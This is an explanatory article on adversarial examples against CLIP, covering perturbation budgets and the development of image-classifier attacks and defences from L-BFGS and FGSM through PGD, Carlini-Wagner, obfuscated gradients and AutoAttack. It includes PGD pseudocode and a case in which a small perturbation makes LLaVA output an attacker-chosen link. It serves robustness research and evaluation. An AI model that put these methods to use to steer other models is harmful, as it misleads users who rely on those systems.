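# Adversarial examples against CLIP, from the first attacks on image classifiers to the present

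## What an adversarial example is and how CLIP works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns photographs. For example, the original and the altered picture look the same to a person, but the model labels one "dog" and the other "cat". Research on such inputs grew rapidly from 2013, starting with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, has no such list. It consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together to turn a picture and a fitting description into similar lists of numbers. Attacks on classifiers still work on CLIP almost unchanged, because anyone who uses CLIP to label pictures first turns it into an ordinary classifier.

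### The definition

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, define an adversarial example by its distance from a natural input. Take an image x with the correct label y, and write C(z) for the label that a model assigns to an image z. Then z is an adversarial example for x if

C(z) ≠ y and ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote a measure of the change's size, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest size allowed. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applies the same condition to CLIP and also requires z itself to be an image, so every colour value must stay within its permitted range. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines the term more loosely in its official vocabulary, where the altered sample stays similar to the original, for instance by some distance metric, while the prediction changes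 as the attacker chooses.

The budget rests on the assumption that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows, so y is still the right label for z. Without this limit, an attacker could paste a cat over the dog, and "cat" would be the correct answer.

Papers define a successful attack differently, which changes the numbers they report. Carlini and colleagues note that many require the model to have labelled x correctly before the attack, while some count any change of label as a success. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 images correctly and an attack leaves 15 of them correct. Robust accuracy, the share of all images still labelled correctly under attack, is 15%. The attack's success rate is 75% if only the 60 originally correct images count (45 of 60), and 85% if every wrong label under attack counts.

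### How large is 2/255?

The original CLIP models mostly take images of 224×224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image of this size consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and attack code usually divides by 255 to get values from 0 to 1.

Two measures of size dominate the literature. For a perturbation δ = z − x, the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance:

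‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

An L∞ budget of 2/255 therefore lets each of the 150,528 values change by up to two colour steps, less than 1% of the range. The largest L2 norm possible within this budget is √150,528 × 2/255, or about 3.04, reached when every value changes by the full two steps.

A change that fits an L2 budget of 3.04 can still far exceed an L∞ budget of 2/255. For example, turning three black pixels white changes nine values by 1 each, which gives an L2 norm of 3 but an L∞ norm of 1, the full range of a value. Because an L2 budget allows large changes to a few values and an L∞ budget allows only small changes, though to every value, a robust accuracy figure is nearly meaningless unless the norm is given. Most work on CLIP uses L∞. Schlarmann and colleagues test at 2/255 and 4/255, and describe 4/255 as standard for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs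 used in much of this research. At 4/255, the largest possible L2 norm doubles to about 6.09.

The effect of a 2/255 budget also depends on where in the pipeline the attacker applies it. CIFAR-10, a common test set, has images of 32×32 pixels, or 3,072 values, and CLIP's preprocessing enlarges them to 224×224. This gives an attacker 49 times as many values to adjust after the enlargement as before it. OpenAI's code then subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.27. A budget of 2/255 applied after that division equals about half a colour step in the original picture. A difference between two published figures may therefore come from either of these choices.

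Even two colour steps leave an enormous space to search. A stored value can move by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so the number of images within the budget runs to more than 105,000 digits. This is why robustness is hard to measure. Carlini and colleagues give the usual definition as the worst-case loss L (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), averaged over images:

average over (x, y) of the maximum of L(f(z), y), taken over all z within ε of x,

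where f is the model. They also give an alternative, the average size of the smallest perturbation that works. Both quantities are computable in principle and intractable in practice, so testers run an attack, which is a search, and report the worst image it found. A measured robust accuracy is for this reason only an upper limit. A better attack can lower it, and nothing in the measurement says by how much.

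Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a highly limited model of real threats. A person who posts a picture online can crop it, put a sticker on it or write across it, and all of these changes exceed a budget of 2/255. They defend norm budgets on the grounds that a model that fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. They don't claim that a model that withstands tiny perturbations will also withstand realistic attacks, so passing such a test is little evidence that a model can handle a sticker.

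### What the attacker is after, and what the attacker has

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker picked. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the untargeted condition as C(z) ≠ y and the targeted condition as C(z) = y*, where C(z) is the classifier's label for the adversarial example z, y is the correct label, and y* is the attacker's target. The targeted condition is harder to meet because, when y* is a wrong label, any example that meets it also meets the untargeted one. How much harder depends on the target. Changing the label from husky to malamute is a small step, and an untargeted attack on a model with many similar classes may cause only a mistake of that kind.

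Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights and gradients. For each of the 150,528 values in the image, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target's weights. The attacker can either send images to the target and observe its outputs, or build the example on a surrogate, a model the attacker does control, and hope that it transfers to the target.

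Definitions of white-box, gray-box and black-box attacks vary. NIST classifies query attacks as black-box. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) classifies them as gray-box, meaning the attacker has partial knowledge, and reserves black-box for transfer attacks. NIST also requires a white-box attacker to know the training data. By that definition, hardly anyone outside OpenAI has ever made a white-box attack on the original CLIP, because the company published the weights but not the training pairs. Nearly all work on CLIP ignores this requirement and uses "white-box" to mean full knowledge of the weights and gradients, as *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) does.

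White-box testing is the most common setting in the field, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately. Carlini and colleagues add an argument from cryptography, that a defender should not count on keeping the method secret. A model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true. White-box access is a realistic assumption for CLIP because anyone can download the weights for free, so any attacker can obtain the image encoder of a product that uses them unmodified.

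### How OpenAI trained CLIP

OpenAI collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. The image encoder is either a ResNet, an older type of network built from convolutions, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is also a Transformer. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, called an embedding. Both embeddings have the same length (512 numbers in some versions, 768 in others), so CLIP can compare a picture directly with a sentence.

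CLIP compares the image and text vectors by cosine similarity. It scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The release post, OpenAI's *CLIP*, describes the training task as a multiple-choice question: given an image, which of 32,768 randomly sampled pieces of text belongs to it? The paper behind the model, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has the loss as a few lines of pseudocode. Written out, with uᵢ for the scaled embedding of image i, vⱼ for that of text j, N for the number of pairs in a batch and τ for a number called the temperature, it is

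sᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · vⱼ) / τ

L_image = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

L_text = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ]

L = (L_image + L_text) / 2.

The fraction in L_image is the probability the model gives to the right text for image i, out of all N texts in the batch. The fraction in L_text is the probability it gives to the right image for a given text. With N = 32,768, a model that cannot tell the pairs apart gives each candidate a probability of 1/32,768, and its loss is log 32,768, about 10.4. Training raises the cosines of true pairs and lowers those of mismatched ones. The attacks exploit the fact that the formula does not constrain the embedding of an image two colour steps away from a training image.

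The loss would hardly work without the temperature, τ, because cosines only range from −1 to 1. Even if the right text scored 1 and all 32,767 wrong ones scored −1, the unscaled formula would give the right text a probability of about 0.02%. Dividing the cosines by a small τ increases the differences between them. CLIP learns τ along with its weights, starting from 0.07, which multiplies the cosines by about 14. OpenAI capped the multiplier at 100, and the released models ended up at that cap, so their scores are usually calculated as 100 times the cosine.

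### Labelling pictures without training on the labels

Zero-shot classification means labelling an image by whichever class description has the embedding closest to the image's, with no training on those classes. The steps are short:

1. Write a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat".
2. Run the sentences through the text encoder and scale each embedding to length 1. This happens once per task.
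3. Run the image through the image encoder and scale its embedding too.
4. Take the cosine between the image and each sentence, and multiply by 100.
5. Turn the results into probabilities with the softmax function (raise e to the power of each number, then divide by the sum) and choose the class with the highest.

After step 2 the sentences no longer change, so CLIP works like an ordinary image classifier, taking an image and returning one score per class. In OpenAI's description, the text encoder uses the class names to produce a linear classifier on top of the image embedding. Schlarmann and colleagues can therefore run standard attacks on image classifiers against CLIP without changing them.

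The cosines for different labels are close together. Suppose, with invented but typical numbers, that a photograph of a dog has cosines of 0.27, 0.22 and 0.20 with three descriptions. An attacker who lowers the first by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03 changes the label, because the second description now has the higher cosine, 0.25 against 0.24.

| Description | Cosine | Probability | Cosine after the attack | Probability after the attack |
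|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.27 | 99.2% | 0.24 | 26.8% |
| a photo of a cat | 0.22 | 0.7% | 0.25 | 72.7% |
| a photo of a fox | 0.20 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.5% |

The 99.2% comes mostly from the factor of 100, and the underlying margin is small. The image lies about 74° from the dog sentence and 77° from the cat sentence. A relative shift of 0.05 in cosine makes the two scores equal, whether "dog" falls, "cat" rises or each moves half the distance, and any larger shift changes the label. A targeted attack that aims for "fox" has to close a gap of 0.07 and also overtake "cat".

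Xing and colleagues write the attacker's problem as finding the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y). The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In the example, it rises from 0.008 to 1.32. The attacker can adjust 150,528 pixel values to change the difference between two cosine similarities by about 0.05. At ε = 2/255, the original CLIP has practically no resistance.

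Their softmax leaves out the temperature, as printed formulas for CLIP often do. Without the factor of 100, the same three cosines give 34.7%, 33.0% and 32.3%. The label stays the same, since multiplying the cosines by a positive number doesn't change their order. But the loss that the attack maximizes does change, so someone reproducing a result should check the code for the factor instead of relying on the equation.

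With CLIP, an attacker may also know the model but not the user's prompts, a kind of partial access that doesn't arise with fixed classifiers. Xing and colleagues mention work on this setting. Whoever deploys CLIP chooses the prompts, and OpenAI warns that results can be sensitive to their wording. An adversarial example made against "a photo of a dog" may therefore be used against differently worded prompts, or a list that includes a class the attacker never considered. Clean and robust accuracy both depend on the prompts as well as the encoder, so a published figure for "CLIP" is incomplete without the prompts.

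### Where such encoders are in use

Besides labelling, CLIP is used for image search and content moderation, according to Roboflow's *CLIP* (2024), a computer-vision vendor's overview. In search, a program embeds the query and returns the pictures with the nearest embeddings. The builders of LAION, a family of public image-text collections, used CLIP's cosine similarity to filter out pairs whose text did not fit the picture. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to process the user's prompt.

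CLIP's most consequential use for an attacker is probably in large vision-language models, which are language models that accept pictures. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that two such open models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, contain the original CLIP image encoder with its weights frozen. An attacker who can steer the embedding can therefore influence what the language model writes without modifying the language model. In one of their demonstrations, a perturbation of 4/255 on a street scene made LLaVA answer with a web link the attacker chose instead of a description.

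Many newer systems use a successor to CLIP. OpenCLIP is an open-source reimplementation whose best-known models were trained on LAION's public data, so their training pairs, unlike CLIP's, are not secret. Google researchers published SigLIP in 2023 and SigLIP 2 in 2025. SigLIP replaces the multiple-choice loss with a separate yes-or-no question for every combination of image and text in the batch, so its probabilities need not add up to 100%. The predicted class is still the one with the highest cosine, so an attacker still has to close the same kind of gap between two cosines.

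## Attacks on image classifiers, 2013 to 2020

Before CLIP existed, researchers developed the standard methods for finding a perturbation that changes an ordinary image classifier's label. Much of the progress came from disputes over defences. Researchers would publish a network that seemed to resist attack, and others would find that the attack used to test it was too weak. The same mistakes can occur in tests of CLIP, so the failed defences are relevant as well as the attacks.

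### From spam filters to gradients

Spammers were fooling spam filters long before anyone tried to fool image classifiers. Many early filters gave each word a score and added up the scores, so a sender could get past them by misspelling words that counted against a message or adding harmless words that counted in its favour. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated this as a game between a classifier and an opponent who is penalised for every change. Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how many "good words" a spammer has to add.

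In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio and colleagues (2013) used the gradient of a detector's score to choose changes to malicious PDF files. They lowered the score step by step while limiting the distance from the original file, and also tried the method on handwritten digits. Later attacks on images also use a score, its gradient and a limit on the change.

### The L-BFGS attack

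The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who looked for the smallest perturbation r that gives an image x a chosen label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

A label changes abruptly or not at all, so the condition f(x + r) = l has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced it with a loss that falls as the network comes closer to answering l:

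minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

They solved this with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. The constant c sets how heavily the optimiser penalises changes to the image. If c is too high, the image barely changes and the label stays the same, while if c is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem many times with different values of c.

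In the formula Szegedy and colleagues print, the largest c that still produces the label gives the closest example, but they mistakenly describe the search as one for the smallest c that works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) correctly describes it as adjusting c repeatedly, for instance by bisection, to find the closest adversarial example. If c = 1 fails and c = 0.01 works, the next value to try is 0.1.

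Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example close to the original for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In their published sample of photographs, AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, classified every altered picture as an ostrich. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of 28×28 grey pixels, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise was much less effective. Even with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, it left accuracy at 51%.

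They also found that adversarial examples carry over between networks. This finding is the origin of transfer attacks, though the first error rates were modest. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Examples made for one network gave the other an error rate of 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. The 5.9% rate is probably low because the method looks for the closest adversarial example and so stops just past the first network's boundary, where a second network with a slightly different boundary may still give the right answer. Examples meant to transfer should therefore use the whole perturbation budget.

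"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) calculates the largest factor by which each layer of AlexNet can stretch a change in its input, to see how such small changes could matter. The factors run from 2.75 to 11, and their product over all eight layers, leaving out the normalisation layers, is about 790,000. This product is only an upper limit, so a large value doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out within a given distance.

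### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS attacks were slow. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used an argument about linear models to derive a faster attack that computes the gradient only once.

A linear model computes the sum w·x, where w holds one weight for each of the n input values. Add a perturbation η and the output becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

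If no value may change by more than ε, the largest increase in the output comes from moving every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so the perturbation is η = ε sign(w). Each change then adds ε|wᵢ| to the output. If the image has n values and the average weight size is m, the total increase is εmn. For the same ε and m, the increase is therefore larger for images with more values.

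For a CLIP-sized image, n is 150,528. Take weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 2/255:

aligned signs: 150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

random signs: √150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03

The second figure is a standard deviation. It is smaller because most of the contributions cancel when the signs are random. The two perturbations have the same L∞ norm and the same L2 norm, but the first moves the output 388 times as far as the random one typically does.

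| Input | Values | Aligned change | Typical random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| CLIP input | 150,528 | 11.8 | 0.03 |

The table keeps the weights at 0.01 for every image size, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. Networks usually start training with smaller weights when a layer has more inputs, commonly in proportion to 1/√n. With weights scaled this way, the aligned change grows only with √n. The ratio between the two columns is still √n, which is why an attack is so much more effective than noise.

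Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, since designers choose nearly linear components to make training easy. For a small η, the loss is roughly

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η·∇L(x).

The gradient ∇L(x) now plays the part of the weights, so the best perturbation under this approximation is

η = ε sign(∇L(x)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) runs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, then adds a single step to the image in the direction of the gradient's sign. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead.

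On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a plain softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a deeper "maxout" network misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is about 64 colour steps and easy to see, but people can still read the digits because they are almost entirely black and white. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1, measured after preprocessing had changed the scale of the images. For ImageNet there is no error rate, only a single demonstration at ε = 0.007, the well-known panda that a network called GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon.

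FGSM takes little compute, which also made it practical to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the ordinary loss with the loss on FGSM examples, which they recomputed throughout training as the weights changed. The maxout network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of +ε or −ε to every pixel left the error at 86.2%, so the improvement depended on the direction of the perturbations. FGSM takes only one step, however, and a network that resists it may still be vulnerable to attacks that take several.

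### Many small steps

FGSM calculates the gradient once, at the original image. The gradient changes as the image moves, so a full step of ε may head in a direction that was only right at the start. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) took several smaller steps instead and recalculated the gradient after each one. Starting from z₀ = x, their method repeats

zₖ₊₁ = clip(zₖ + α sign(∇L(zₖ))),

where α is the step size and "clip" returns every value to within ε of the original and to the permitted colour range. With ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5/255, a value needs at least four steps to reach the edge of its budget. Kurakin and colleagues also showed that some adversarial pictures still fool a classifier after being photographed.

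Carlini and Wagner compared the two methods and their own L∞ attack on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. For each image, they looked for the smallest ε at which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100%, mean ε 0.004 | 2%, mean ε 0.064 | 0% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100%, mean ε 0.004 | 99%, mean ε 0.01 | 98%, mean ε 0.03 |
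| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 100%, mean ε 0.004 | 100%, mean ε 0.006 | 100%, mean ε 0.01 |

An ε of 0.004 lets an attack change each colour value in a pixel by about one step out of 255. On an undefended network, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses a single gradient, is as good at causing any misclassification as attacks that use many. But it hardly ever makes the network output a chosen label, however large ε is. A defence tested only with FGSM may therefore score well because the attack is weak.

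Gradient methods soon branched out into universal perturbations, techniques for better transfer, printed patches and attacks on a network's internal representations.

### Carlini and Wagner against defensive distillation

By 2016 the most promising defence was Papernot and colleagues' defensive distillation, which reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built three attacks, one each for the L0 norm (the number of changed pixels), the L2 norm and the L∞ norm. All three succeeded against distilled networks on every image they tried.

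Their L2 attack goes back to the problem of finding the closest example, with a different loss. For a perturbation δ and a target label t, it solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·g(x + δ), where

g(z) = max(highest score of any other label − score of t, −κ).

The scores are the logits, the numbers that go into the softmax. For the earlier dog photograph they are 27 for "dog", 22 for "cat" and 20 for "fox" (the cosines times 100), so an attack that aims for "cat" starts at g = 27 − 22 = 5. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once g reaches 0, where the two labels have equal scores. With κ = 2, it keeps falling until "cat" leads by 2, which requires a larger perturbation but makes the example more likely to transfer. The constant c multiplies the loss here, so the search looks for the smallest c that works, whereas the L-BFGS search looks for the largest.

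The attack keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 without clipping by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising w, which can be any number. Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions with three ways of enforcing the range. In that comparison they ran 20 rounds of search for c with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image, compared with one for FGSM. Cross-entropy, until then the usual loss, did worst, with perturbations up to three times as large as those from the best loss. Its gradient was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the adversarial example, so no single value of c worked throughout the gradient descent.

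They also accounted for rounding. An optimiser can change a pixel value by a fraction of a colour step, but an image file stores only whole steps, so saving the image can undo a very small perturbation. They rounded each result and, if this weakened the attack, repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time. On ImageNet they could make the classifier give a picture any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of its pixels.

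Defensive distillation works as follows:

1. Train a network with its scores divided by a temperature T before the softmax.
2. Run it on the training images and record the probabilities it gives to each label.
3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

During training, the second network learns to produce scores about T times larger to make up for the division by T. The scores stay large when the division is removed after training. Carlini and Wagner measured the average total size of the scores at 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. With scores this large, the softmax gives the top label a probability of practically 1. If the runner-up is 1,000 points behind, for example, its probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about e⁻¹⁰³ to zero.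 The gradient of the cross-entropy also rounds to zero, so the attack doesn't change the image.

Distilled networks still had adversarial examples, but the older attacks failed to find them because they had no usable gradient to follow. Dividing the scores by the distillation temperature T, as in training, was enough to make L-BFGS work. Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids the problem by using the scores directly. Distillation did move the nearest adversarial examples somewhat further away (on CIFAR-10, the mean L2 distance for a random target rose from 0.33 to 0.60), but a perturbation of 0.60 is still invisible to most people.

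### PGD and adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. With θ for the network's weights, the aim of training is to

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The attacker solves the inner problem, as before, and the defender solves the outer one by looking for weights that keep the worst-case loss low. If the defender could get the true maximum loss for an image close to zero, no attack within the budget would work on that image.

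For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, PGD, which is Kurakin's method with a random start:

```
input: image x, label y, budget ε, step size α, number of steps K
z = x + uniform random noise in [−ε, ε], separately for each value
z = clip z to [0, 1]
repeat K times:
    g = gradient of L(θ, z, y) with respect to z
    z = z + α · sign(g)
    z = clip z to [x − ε, x + ε]
    z = clip z to [0, 1]
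return z
```

The two clipping steps inside the loop are the "projection", which returns the image to the nearest permitted one. For an L2 budget, the step uses g scaled to length α instead of the sign of g, and the projection shortens z − x to length ε whenever it is longer. Testers often repeat the procedure from several random starts and count an image as robust only if every run fails.

PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher losses, so a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks.

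Adversarial training follows from the formula. For each batch of images, run PGD against the current weights, then update the weights on the resulting adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per batch, which makes training about eight times as expensive. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, their best network had the following accuracy:

| Attack | Access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
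| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | white-box | 45.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | white-box | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | transfer from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | transfer from a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |

The same network at the same budget is 86%, 64%, 56% or 46% robust, depending on the attack. A paper that reported only the last row would make the network look almost invulnerable.

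The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, since the same design reached 95.2% with standard training. It needs a large network, because small ones trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class. Training on FGSM examples takes less compute, but at large perturbation budgets it gave no resistance to PGD, because the networks learned to handle only the narrow range of images that FGSM produces. The defence did much better on MNIST, with 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under 100 steps of PGD from 20 starts.

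### Defences that hid the gradient

Adversarial training was slow, and many groups looked for easier defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year and that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on gradient masking, which leaves adversarial examples in place but makes the gradient useless for finding them. Distillation had done the same by accident. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the budgets the defenders had set.

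Some defences put a step with no usable gradient in front of the network. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding seemed to give 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with a technique they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real encoding in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than for adversarial training without the encoding. For filters that leave a picture almost unchanged, such as JPEG compression, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the filter did nothing.

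Other defences used randomness. One resized each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, so a gradient calculated for one position was wrong for the next. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that an attack covering more of the random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0% by averaging the gradient over many random draws at each step, a technique called Expectation over Transformation.

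PixelDefend, a third approach, first purified each picture by using a generative model to search for a more natural-looking image nearby. This takes so many consecutive calculations that the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back through them. BPDA also broke this defence, reducing its claimed accuracy of 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, the defence that was only partly broken, cleans up images in a similar way. The attack on it succeeded for 45% of the images.

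They could not reduce the claims for the remaining two defences, and both were forms of adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' method.

Masking often shows in a defender's own results. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- The attack fails on some images even with an unlimited budget.
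- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each of the five signs of masked gradients means that the gradient attack has missed adversarial examples. One of the signs appeared in the original results for thermometer encoding, where examples transferred from another network brought accuracy down to 67%, while the white-box attack, which had far more information, left it at 80%. However, a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs.

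Athalye and colleagues recommend testing each defence with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and effort, and defenders most often have to do this themselves, even though they want the attack to fail.

### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that anyone could run without adjusting anything. They attributed PGD's failures mainly to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and changed both.

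Their version, Auto-PGD or APGD, starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range of a value, and shortens the steps when progress stalls. It also adds some momentum: each move is 75% the new step and 25% a continuation of the last one. The user chooses only the number of iterations. With 100 iterations, the algorithm checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step if either of these holds:

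- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved since the last check, and the step size did not change at that check either.

At the first check, for instance, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. The attack explores during the long stretch before the first check, then refines what it has found during the shorter stretches between later checks.

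The new loss is the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR. With z_y for the score of the correct label and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest of all scores, it is

DLR = −(z_y − highest score of any other label) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The loss is negative while the predicted label is correct and positive once it is wrong. The dog photograph from earlier, with scores of 27, 22 and 20, has a DLR of −(27 − 22)/(27 − 20), or about −0.71. After the attack, with scores of 24, 25 and 20, the DLR is +0.2. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally. Without CLIP's factor of 100, the cosines of 0.27, 0.22 and 0.20 also give −0.71, whereas the cross-entropy rises from 0.008 to 1.06. Inflating the scores, as distillation did, therefore no longer hides the gradient.

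AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted.
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, once for each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between the correct label and a target, treating that boundary as flat at each step. It too runs against nine targets.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

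The gradient attacks make 19 runs of 100 iterations in all. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The targeted DLR loss divides by z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2, so it needs at least four labels, and attacking nine target labels requires at least ten. A CLIP user with only two or three descriptions therefore cannot run the standard version unchanged.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publication for 48 of them. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the other network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of PGD. They also tested nine networks with random components, using a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness. Robust accuracy was again lower than published for all nine,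 by more than 10 points for seven of them.

Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack is not enough. They come from Mądry and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). The figures are accuracies in percent, at ε = 8/255 or 0.031.

| Network | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
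| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the network by Pang and colleagues, APGD with cross-entropy leaves 89.48% of the images correctly classified, but with the DLR loss it leaves none. On the network by Xiao and colleagues, the black-box attack lowers accuracy more than any white-box attack, which is one of the five signs of masking. The network by Mądry and colleagues loses only three points, and the results of the three gradient attacks on it differ by at most half a point. So their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for their own network, but it can't be relied on for networks with other defenses.

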